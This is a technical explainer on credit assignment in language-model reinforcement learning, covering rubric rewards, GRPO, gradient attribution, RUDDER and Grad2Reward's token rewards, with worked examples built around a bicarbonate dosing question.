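# Turning one judgement of a finished answer into token rewards with gradient attribution

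## Why one verdict on a finished answer is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model, called the *policy*, writes an answer as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A scoring procedure gives the finished answer a number, its reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each answer usually gets one reward, however long it is. Working out how much each part of the answer contributed to that reward is the *credit assignment* problem. A survey by Zhang (2026), *From Reasoning to Agentic*, covers 69 papers on this problem in language models alone, from January 2024 to July 2026.

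Gradient attribution is one approach to the problem. If a neural network produced the score, we can use its gradients to estimate how strongly each token affected the score. The training algorithm can then give different tokens different rewards.

### From a rubric to one number

A program can check the results of some tasks. It can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the answer key, or run a piece of code against its tests. A medical question usually has neither an answer key nor tests. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and a reply can go wrong anywhere because, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues argue in *Grad2Reward* (2026), every part of it has to be sound.

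*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles such questions with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one question. One of its questions is about a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, with a blood pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies the deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq rather than give the full amount at once, because rapid overcorrection carries its own risks.

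The rubric for this question has seven criteria. A *judge*, meaning a language model that reads a finished answer and says whether it meets a stated criterion, checks them one at a time. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The published rubric has weights from 5 for an essential point down to −1 for a pitfall. The weights add up to 21 with the pitfall included, so a flawless answer, which avoids it, would score 22/21, more than full marks. In training, Gunjal and colleagues used a simpler scale with one positive weight per category, and they worded each pitfall as something a good answer does. The table applies that scale to four invented answers.

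| Criterion | Category and weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | Essential, 1.0 | yes | no | no | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential, 1.0 | no | yes | no | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important, 0.7 | no | yes | no | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the safer dose | Important, 0.7 | no | no | no | no |
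| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important, 0.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reads the deficit as severe, calling for caution | Optional, 0.3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall, 0.9 | no | yes | no | no |
| **Reward (points out of 5.3)** | | **0.32** | **0.49** | **0.19** | **0** |

Answer A applies the formula correctly but then tells the doctor to give the whole 780 mEq. Answer B recommends the safe dose with good reasons but shows no arithmetic. Answer C describes the patient but never names a dose. Answer D is useless. A's score of 0.32 does not indicate which criteria it failed or where in the text it failed them.

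Rubrics do seem to work as a training signal. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria physicians wrote. The model scored 23.9% when the judge only rated each training answer from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric. In the rubric run, the judge saw the whole rubric and returned a single rating, which did better overall than the weighted sum. The exact weights may not matter much. In a separate comparison, rubrics without the importance categories gave 38.8%, against 37.2% with them.

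The formula also covers tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics problems. The rubric then has one criterion, "the final answer is correct", with a weight of 1. With either kind of task, the training algorithm receives one number for the whole answer.

### One advantage for every token

The usual algorithm for learning from that number is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward at each point in the answer. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO drops it. Instead it samples several answers to the same question and scores each one against the group:

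$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This $\hat A_i$ is the *advantage* of answer $i$. It multiplies the update of every token in that answer. A positive advantage makes the token likelier in its context and a negative one makes it less likely. Leaving aside some safeguards that limit the size of each step, token $t$ contributes

$$\hat A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

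to the update, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $x$ for the question, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written so far. The second factor depends on $t$. The advantage does not.

Suppose the four bicarbonate answers form one group. Their rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so the advantages are +0.39 for A, +1.34 for B, −0.34 for C and −1.39 for D. Answer A scored above average, so GRPO makes all of it more likely, including the sentence that recommends 780 mEq at once.

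If D were instead a complete answer that earned a reward of 1, the mean would rise to 0.50 and A's advantage would fall to −0.58, although A is unchanged. GRPO would then make the dangerous recommendation less likely, which is good, but it would also make the correct use of the formula less likely. In both cases, it moves the probabilities of the two sentences in the same direction.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage because the reward comes only at the end, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). The *return* at a token is the sum of the token rewards from there to the end of the answer, so a single reward at the end makes the return the same at every position. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which is its single expectation for the whole question, from each return. PPO's second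 network computes a separate expectation after each token, so PPO's advantages can differ within an answer. Subtracting the group mean also makes the advantages in a group add up to zero. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When those rewards are close together, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias. Leaving out the division changes the size of the advantage, but every token in an answer still gets the same advantage.

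### Why length makes it worse

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, put the trouble into a short formula. Suppose that each token made some unseen contribution $a_t$, and that the contributions add up to the advantage of the answer. The update for token $t$ then splits into two parts:

$$a_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \Big(\sum_{s \neq t} a_s\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

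The first part is token $t$'s own contribution. The second is the contribution of all the other tokens, which is noise when judging token $t$. If the contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the noise in an answer of $T$ tokens has $T-1$ times the variance of the signal, or 499 times for a 500-token answer. According to Zhang's survey, answers to easy mathematics problems are about that long, and answers to hard competition problems run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens.

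GRPO can learn from long answers, and DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The noise largely cancels over many sampled answers. A bad dosing sentence will turn up in weak answers as well as decent ones, and on balance its likelihood should fall, but the policy has to write many answers before that happens. Finer credit could therefore help mostly by speeding up learning from the same samples, and perhaps by producing a better policy at the end of a limited budget.

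The formula is also a simplification, which Li and colleagues use only for analysis. Tokens do not contribute separately. In "do not give the full dose", the word "not" has no value apart from the words around it, so dividing the reward among tokens requires choosing how to split their joint contribution.

A more direct remedy is to score more often. An ordinary *reward model* gives one numerical score to the finished answer, while a *process reward model* (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, so the step that contains the error can get a low score. But a PRM needs training data that marks which steps are right. Such labels are expensive even in mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the need for them makes PRMs hard to extend to open-ended tasks. A PRM also gives every token in a step the same score, and a single step can run to hundreds of tokens, as Wu, Tan and colleagues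 point out in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026).

### Reading contributions off a gradient

Judges, reward models and PRMs, unlike an answer key, are neural networks with differentiable outputs.

A language model first replaces each input token with an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that represents the token. We write $e_1, \dots, e_T$ for the embeddings of an answer's tokens, and $F(e_1, \dots, e_T)$ for the output of interest, for instance the logarithm of the probability that the judge outputs "True". The *gradient* of $F$ with respect to $e_t$, written $g_t$, is the vector of rates at which $F$ changes as each coordinate of $e_t$ changes. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, computes the gradients for all the tokens.

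A slope becomes a contribution with the help of a first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation of a curved function by a straight one near a given point. If each embedding shifts by a small amount $\Delta_t$, then

$$F(e_1 + \Delta_1, \dots, e_T + \Delta_T) \approx F(e_1, \dots, e_T) + \sum_t g_t^\top \Delta_t$$

Zhang and colleagues choose the shift $\Delta_t = -e_t$, which turns every embedding into the zero vector. Rearranging gives

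$$F(e_1, \dots, e_T) - F(0, \dots, 0) \approx \sum_t g_t^\top e_t$$

The left side is the output for the real answer minus the output for a blank one. The right side is a sum with one term per token. Each term, $g_t^\top e_t$, is *gradient × embedding*, the inner product of a token's embedding with the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding, and can be positive or negative.

The blank is the *reference input*, the neutral input against which the method measures a token's contribution. It need not be zero. Wu and colleagues use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that carries little content in an answer. The exact contribution of token $t$ is the change in the score when the padding token replaces it. Computing this directly would take an extra run of the reward model for each token, so they approximate it with $g_t^\top(e_t - e_{\text{ref}})$, which takes one forward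 and one backward pass for all the tokens together.

Suppose $F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, the real input is $(2, 1)$, and the reference input is $(0, 0)$. $F$ is linear, so its gradient is $(3, -2)$ everywhere. The first input contributes $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the second contributes $-2 \times 1 = -2$. These sum to 4, the change in output from 1 at the reference to 5 at the real input, so the constant 1 is not attributed to either input.

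With $(1, 1)$ as the reference input, the contributions are $3 \times (2 - 1) = 3$ and $-2 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. They again sum to the change in the output, now from 2 to 5. The second input's contribution has changed from −2 to 0 even though the function and the real input are the same, so a contribution means little unless one knows the reference.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses *completeness* to mean that the contributions sum to the change in output between the reference input and the real one. Gradient × embedding has this property for linear functions. For a language model, the sum is only approximate, and sometimes badly wrong, because the model is far from linear and going from a blank answer to a real one is a large change.

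*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, restores it. The method draws a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$, takes the gradient at points along the line, and averages:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes a single coordinate, and a token's contribution is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. In the linear example the slope never changes, so integrated gradients and the single gradient give the same result. For a deep network they can differ greatly, but integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. That is a strong reason to use a single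 gradient in a training run that scores many thousands of answers.

Computing gradients also requires access to the judge's weights. The judge Gunjal and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini, is available only through an OpenAI service that returns text and no gradients.

### What to attribute, and what to do with the result

The methods differ first in which output they take the gradient of. Grad2Reward uses the judge's verdict on a criterion, so it identifies which tokens pushed the judge towards "True". P2T, by Wu and colleagues, uses the score that a PRM gives to a step. DATC, introduced by Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, uses a reward model's score for the whole answer.

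In mathematics the reward often comes from a rule that compares two strings, and such a rule has no useful gradient. Li and colleagues' method, OAR, therefore measures how strongly each token of the reasoning affects the policy's own prediction of the final answer. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) does something similar, using the likelihood of the final answer that the policy wrote. Under either method, a token may score highly because it strongly affected which answer the policy gave, even if it didn't help make that answer right. Both methods also require a final answer that a program can locate in the text, and a reply about bicarbonate may not have one.

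The second difference is how the methods use the contributions. The contributions can't serve directly as rewards, because even with perfect completeness, the contributions to a judge's verdict add up to a change in log-probability, not to the 0.32 points that answer A earned. Grad2Reward and P2T convert them into *token rewards*, shares of the reward that belong to single tokens. Grad2Reward computes the advantages from these alone, while P2T adds them to the advantage that GRPO has already computed from the final result. DATC, OAR and GRAIL instead multiply GRPO's advantage by a weight for each token, which is larger for tokens that seem to matter more.

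The choice matters for answer A, whose advantage in the first group was +0.39. Multiplying that advantage by a positive weight can shrink it almost to zero for the tokens in "give 780 mEq", but can't make it negative. New token rewards can in principle discourage those tokens, because they allow tokens in the same answer to have advantages of opposite sign.

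## How RUDDER split a delayed reward in 2018

Delayed rewards were a problem in reinforcement learning long before anyone applied it to language models. In a video game, points may arrive hundreds of frames after the move that earned them. In *RUDDER* (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards"), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the final score from the record of a game, measured how much each step contributed to the prediction, and divided the reward accordingly. Grad2Reward, P2T and DATC use much the same approach.

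One complete game is an *episode*. At each step the policy receives a *state*, such as the current screen, and picks an *action*. For a language model, the state is the question plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole answer.

### Predicting the return after every step

RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Its training data are finished episodes with their returns, which makes this an ordinary regression problem. The LSTM learns to predict the final return after every step as well as at the end. If $\hat G_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, the new reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

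$$h_t = \hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$$

These changes add up to the last prediction minus the first. The first is a constant, and RUDDER counts it as part of the total. The last prediction rarely equals the actual return, so RUDDER also distributes the remainder, either as one extra reward at the end or in equal parts over all the steps. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER for comparison, rescales the differences instead.

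RUDDER feeds the LSTM the change from each state to the next, instead of the states themselves. Suppose the agent picks up a key early in the game and needs it to earn the reward. Every later state includes the fact that the agent has the key, so a network given full states could predict the return from the last one alone, without storing anything about when the agent took the key. With changes as input, the key appears only at the step where the agent takes it. The LSTM has to store information about that step to predict the return, and RUDDER assigns the reward to it.

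### Why the best policy stays the same

Moving rewards around might change which policy is best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues rule this out with *return equivalence*. Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both.

Let $p_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the episode $\tau$, and let $r_t$ and $r'_t$ be the old and new rewards. A redistribution keeps the total of each episode, without discounting later rewards, so $\sum_t r'_t = \sum_t r_t$. The probabilities depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. For every policy, therefore,

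$$\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau) \sum_t r'_t(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau) \sum_t r_t(\tau)$$

The two sides are the policy's expected returns under the new and old rewards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Since every policy keeps its expected return, the same policies remain optimal.

The proof covers any redistribution that keeps the total rewards the same, even one that gives the whole reward at the first step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore also define an *optimal* redistribution, in which the expected sum of all later rewards is zero after every step. This happens when each reward equals the change in the true expected return, which the differences between the LSTM's successive predictions approximate. The immediate reward then shows how good an action was without waiting for the rest of the episode. One version of RUDDER therefore trains the policy on immediate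 rewards alone. If the LSTM is inaccurate, return equivalence gives no guarantee for that version, because the proof is about the sum of the rewards.

An older result also concerns changes to the reward that leave the best policy alone. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent earns an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

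$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. In that case the extra rewards add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, so the policy cannot change the sum if both are fixed. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that these extra rewards preserve the optimal policy, and that any other kind may not, unless one assumes more about the task. RUDDER's redistributions need not have this form. They start from the reward an episode earned, whereas the 1999 result is about extra rewards that are safe for any task.

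Shaping also leaves the original reward at the end of the episode. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting with different guesses about how good each action is. The late reward still has to pass back through those estimates. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried potentials built from the LSTM's own predictions in a grid world with a delay of 20 steps. Ordinary shaping needed at least 170,000 episodes, the best variant of shaping about 36,000, and RUDDER about 1,000. But a learner that uses complete returns, as GRPO does, solves this task very quickly, so we can learn little about GRPO from this result.

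### One early choice and 52 Atari games

Another artificial task, The Choice, does include a learner that uses complete returns. Only the first decision, between + and −, matters. After that, the agent moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, whatever it does. At the end it receives an amount that depends on how many charged states it visited, and a bonus if it chose +. The amount for charged states averages zero, but it varies between episodes, and more so in longer ones.

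A learner given only the total must average over many episodes to find the bonus. An accurate LSTM can assign the random gains and losses to the steps where they occurred, which leaves the effect of the choice at the first step. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs. Q-learning updates its estimate for each action from its estimates for the next step.

| Method | Delay of 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
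|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, with prediction differences | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,667 |
| Complete returns (Monte Carlo) | 10,921 | 22,911 | 41,922 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 171,572 | 305,894 |

The number of episodes RUDDER needs hardly changes with the delay, while the learner with complete returns goes from needing 3 times as many as RUDDER to 11 times as many. The task suits RUDDER, since the visited states explain all of the noise. The paper's abstract describes RUDDER as exponentially faster than methods like Q-learning, but the advantage seems smaller in these numbers. The number of episodes Q-learning needed grew 2.6-fold from 10 to 20 steps but only 1.8-fold from 20 to 30, whereas exponential growth would have given the same factor both times.

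The results on Atari games are more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, for 200 million frames each. At the end of training, PPO scored higher with RUDDER in 29 games, lower in 20, and practically the same in 3.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
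| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |

Bowling is close to the ideal case for RUDDER because the points arrive only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after the first relevant action. In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen, which earns no points at that moment. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" attributes most of the failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Q*bert, and produced spurious rewards in Hero. Both versions scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent struggled to find any reward, a problem that redistributing rewards can do little to solve.

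### Other ways to measure a contribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered several ways to measure how much each input contributed to the LSTM's predicted return. The simplest is *sensitivity analysis*, which uses the plain gradient of the prediction. They rejected it partly because gradients can explode or vanish over long sequences and make learning unstable, but mainly because a gradient measures the effect of a slight change in an input, which may have little to do with how much the input contributed.

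Suppose the return is $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the amount of fuel collected, and the agent has collected 3 units. A little more or less fuel doesn't change the return, so the gradient is zero, even though the return would have been zero without fuel. Gradient × embedding also gives zero, because it multiplies that gradient by 3. Integrated gradients correctly credits the fuel with the full return of 1. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 1/3, which is then multiplied by 3.

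*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works backwards from the network's output. It divides each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its input. The total stays the same at every layer, down to the inputs. Positive and negative contributions can cancel and distort the proportions, so RUDDER introduces an LSTM designed for LRP, with memory that can only grow.

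RUDDER used LRP in a small task called Charge-Discharge and prediction differences in The Choice, the shaping comparison and the 52 Atari games. An early experiment on the Atari games Bowling and Venture used integrated gradients. That version scored 109 in Bowling after 12 million frames, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 77 after 200 million. In Venture it scored 1,147, behind only Ape-X, which scored 1,813 after 22.8 billion frames. The early and late Atari experiments differ in too many ways to show which attribution method is better.

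Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise RUDDER's use of integrated gradients because the straight line from a zero vector to the real state is unrelated to how states change in a game. They instead follow the sequence of states that occurred, with the final state as the reference input.

### Rewards that depend on what came later

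Another reason Arjona-Medina and colleagues came to prefer prediction differences is that a difference between successive predictions depends only on what has happened so far. Integrated gradients and LRP work on the finished sequence, so the reward they assign to an early step also depends on later steps. The researchers argue that this adds variance. It can also mislead the policy, as a three-step example shows.

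An agent either takes a key or leaves it, then walks to a door and either opens it or leaves it shut. The return $F = x_1 x_3$ is 1 if the agent took the key and opened the door, and 0 otherwise. Here $x_1$ is 1 if it took the key, and $x_3$ is 1 if it opened the door. At this point in training, the policy takes the key half the time and opens the door half the time, so the expected return is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 once the agent has the key. The table compares two episodes that both begin with taking the key.

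| Method | Outcome | Step 1: key | Step 2: walk | Step 3: door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differences | Opened | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Prediction differences | Left shut | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Opened | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Left shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With prediction differences, the key earns 0.25 in both episodes. With integrated gradients it earns 0.5 or nothing, depending on what the agent does two steps later. Both methods account for the full return, once we add the starting prediction of 0.25 to the differences. (A single gradient multiplied by the input would give 1 to the key and 1 to the door, twice the actual return.)

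Many algorithms evaluate an action by the return from that step onwards, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. At step 3, prediction differences give +0.5 for opening the door and −0.5 for leaving it shut. The gap of 1 equals the value of opening the door. With integrated gradients, the gap is only 0.5, because they assign the other half of that value to step 1, which the return from step 3 leaves out.

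If opening the door also subtracted 0.6 points, it would still add 0.4 overall. But the return from step 3 would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for opening the door and 0 for leaving it shut, so the policy would learn to leave it shut, even though the episode totals are still correct and opening it is still optimal. This happens because the return from step 3 leaves out an earlier reward that the action did change. Using the episode's total at every step would fix the error, but then every step would again get the same number.

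Prediction differences avoid the problem, but they need a network that can score unfinished sequences. RED, a later method for language models, gets such scores from a reward model. Grad2Reward takes its gradients on finished answers, so it assigns token rewards in hindsight, and its returns can have the same problem.

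## How Grad2Reward turns a judge's gradient into token rewards

Zhang and colleagues published Grad2Reward in February 2026. As in ordinary rubric training, a judge checks a finished answer against one criterion at a time. When the verdict is "true", Grad2Reward also computes the verdict's gradient, uses it to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict, and divides the criterion's points among the tokens.

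### From a verdict to token rewards

During training, the judge receives the conversation and one criterion, and returns a single true-or-false field. For the final tests, Zhang and colleagues use a different prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict. Leaving the explanation out during training suits a gradient method, because some of the answer's influence on the verdict would otherwise pass through the words of the explanation, and a gradient that holds those words fixed would miss it.

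Let $p_j$ be the probability that the judge gives to "true" on criterion $j$. For each criterion that the answer meets, a backward pass through the judge gives the gradient $g_{j,t}$ of $\log p_j$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of every token in the answer. The token's score is gradient × embedding:

$$b_{j,t} = g_{j,t}^\top e_t$$

A softmax turns the scores into shares. It exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total:

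$$\alpha_{j,t} = \frac{\exp(b_{j,t}/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(b_{j,s}/\tau)}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are. At a low temperature, the highest-scoring tokens get nearly all of the reward, and at a high one, all tokens get about the same amount.

Grad2Reward then multiplies each share by the amount that the criterion added to the answer's reward, and sums over the criteria:

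$$r_t = \sum_j \frac{w_j c_j}{\sum_l w_l} \, \alpha_{j,t}$$

As before, $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. For each criterion, the shares add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to the reward of the whole answer, as RUDDER's return equivalence requires.

The last step is to compute the return $G_{i,t}$ for each token $t$ of each answer $i$, by adding up the token rewards from there to the end, and to compare it with the rest of the group:

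$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

Grad2Reward computes the mean and standard deviation over every token of every answer in the group. These advantages replace the single advantage that GRPO gives each answer.

Grad2Reward applies the softmax to each criterion separately, so one backward pass can't cover a whole rubric. Zhang and colleagues train on 32 questions at a time, with 8 answers to each. With seven criteria per question, as in the bicarbonate rubric, the judge gives 1,792 verdicts per batch, and each "true" verdict needs its own backward pass.

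### The judge is a frozen copy of the policy

Zhang and colleagues get access to the judge's weights by using a copy of the policy as the judge. They copy the model before training starts, freeze the copy, and use it to judge everything the policy writes during training. They call this *self-judging*.

Freezing the copy matters because a judge that changed along with the policy could become more lenient, which would raise rewards without improving the answers. The drawback is that the judge has only the initial model's knowledge, while the policy it assesses may have surpassed it.

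The copy also splits text into the same tokens as the policy, so each share belongs to exactly one token that the policy chose. DATC depends on this match, and Hu and colleagues pair each policy with a reward model that has the same vocabulary. Grad2Reward doesn't strictly need it. Zhang and colleagues also tried a Llama judge with a Qwen policy, but that pairing requires converting shares for the judge's tokens into shares for the policy's tokens.

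### A four-word example

Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question is "Give 150 mEq slowly", and each word counts as one token. The rubric has a single criterion, the right dose. The judge accepts this answer, and its four words score 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.1. The only other answer in the group, "Give 780 mEq now", fails and gets a reward of 0. The temperature is 1.

| | Give | 150 | mEq | slowly |
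|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Exponential of the score | 1.221 | 4.482 | 0.741 | 1.105 |
| Share, here also the token reward | 0.162 | 0.594 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Return | 1 | 0.838 | 0.245 | 0.146 |
| Advantage | 1.89 | 1.47 | −0.09 | −0.35 |

All four returns of the failed answer are 0. The eight returns have a mean of 0.279 and a standard deviation of 0.381, so each word of the failed answer gets an advantage of −0.73. GRPO would have given +1 to every word of the successful answer and −1 to every word of the failed one.

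The word "150" gets most of the reward, as it should. But "Give" has the largest advantage, even though it gets only 16% of the reward, because its return also includes the rewards of all the words after it. The policy learns to avoid "slowly", even though it is good advice and has a positive score, because most of the reward went to the words before it.

### How far the Taylor argument goes

Zhang and colleagues justify the scores with the first-order Taylor expansion of the judge's output, but the expansion doesn't establish everything they claim. They argue that gradient × embedding keeps the direction of each token's effect, and that this makes the token rewards consistent with the overall training objective.

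Grad2Reward takes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict, but the reward depends only on the verdict itself. If better wording raises the judge's probability of "true" from 0.7 to 0.95, the log-probability rises by 0.31 and the reward stays the same. A much smaller change in probability can turn a "false" into a "true" and earn the full points.

The expansion also moves every embedding to zero at once. In the example the scores add up to 1.5. If the judge's probability of "true" was 0.9, the expansion implies a plausible probability of $0.9/e^{1.5} = 0.2$ for a blank answer. But nothing in the method prevents the scores from adding up to −0.5, which would imply an impossible probability of 1.48. The expansion has no term for interactions, such as the one between "150" and "mEq". Running the judge once more on the blank input would show how far off the total is for a given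 answer.

The softmax then removes whatever completeness the scores had. Its shares add up to 1 for any scores, even random ones, so token rewards that add up to the right total are no evidence for the attribution. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 2.2 from each score in the example gives −2.0, −0.7, −2.5 and −2.1, which would mean that every word counted against the answer, but the shares stay the same. For the same reason, "mEq" gets 10% of the reward despite its negative score.

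The softmax has a practical advantage because it keeps every share between 0 and 1. Dividing each score by the total would keep the signs and give 0.13, 1, −0.2 and 0.07, but the results would become enormous whenever positive and negative scores nearly cancelled. The softmax can't make a noisy gradient accurate, though. In P2T, Wu and colleagues limit the effect of such noise by giving every token in a step the step's own score as a baseline and adding the attributed part to that. Grad2Reward has no such baseline, so a token can lose nearly all of its own reward to an error in the gradient.

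### The missing temperature

At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "150" would rise from 59% to 86%. At a temperature of 5, it would fall to 31%, close to an equal share of 25%.

The length of the answer has an even larger effect. Suppose one token in a 500-token answer scores 1.5 and all the others score 0. At a temperature of 1, that token gets 0.9% of the reward. The temperature would have to be about 0.23 for it to get the 59% that "150" received in the four-word answer.

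The size of the scores also varies, partly with the judge's confidence. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem in DATC, where the size of the scores differs between answers and changes during training. A fixed temperature can then concentrate the weights on a few tokens in one answer and spread them almost evenly in another. DATC therefore sets a temperature for each answer, whereas Grad2Reward takes one value of $\tau$ as an input.

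Zhang and colleagues' appendix on policy training doesn't give that value. It lists the learning rate ($10^{-6}$), the clipping ratio (0.2), the maximum answer length (4,096 tokens) and a temperature of 0.7, but that temperature is for sampling answers from the policy. The omission is serious because, in answers of several hundred tokens, an ordinary value such as 1 would make the shares almost equal unless some scores were large, and the gradient would then have little influence on training.

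### Why early tokens come out ahead

If no criterion has a negative weight, every token reward is positive or zero, so the return and the advantage never rise from one token to the next. The judge's gradient determines only where and by how much they fall. With equal shares of 0.25, the four advantages in the example would be 1.86, 1.18, 0.51 and −0.17. Grad2Reward would therefore differ from GRPO even if the gradient contained no information.

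The order of an answer's sentences therefore matters a good deal. Answer A in the bicarbonate group applied the formula and used the patient's blood values, which earned it 0.32, and then recommended giving the whole 780 mEq at once. Most of the reward is likely to come before that dangerous recommendation, so the recommendation has a small return and probably a negative advantage, as we would want. If the answer had opened with the recommendation and done the arithmetic afterwards, the same sentence would have had a return of about 0.32, and the policy would probably have learned to repeat it.

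Using one mean for all positions also adds noise. "Give" opens both answers in the example, so it can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. GRPO's +1 and −1 cancel for this word, while Grad2Reward's +1.89 and −0.73 leave +1.16. This surplus averages out over many samples, because subtracting a constant from all the returns at one position doesn't change the average update. But much of the case for token rewards is that they reduce noise.

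*DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO for a PRM that scores each step of an answer. That version normalises the individual rewards and then adds up the later ones, whereas Grad2Reward adds first and normalises afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also give a variant based on RLOO, a leave-one-out method. This variant subtracts the average return in the other answers and doesn't divide by a standard deviation. The table shows all three methods applied to the example.

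| Method | Give | 150 | mEq | slowly | Words of the failed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad2Reward with GRPO | 1.89 | 1.47 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.73 each |
| Grad2Reward with RLOO | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.56 each |
| Same token rewards, *DeepSeekMath*'s order | 2.65 | 2.46 | −0.03 | 0.11 | −2.65, −1.99, −1.33, −0.66 |

With *DeepSeekMath*'s order, the two copies of "Give" cancel exactly, and "slowly" gets a small positive advantage. But this order lets the sums build up over long answers. If the failed answer had 40 words, its first word would get −9.7. The build-up is much smaller for a PRM with a handful of steps per solution than for a method with a reward for every token.

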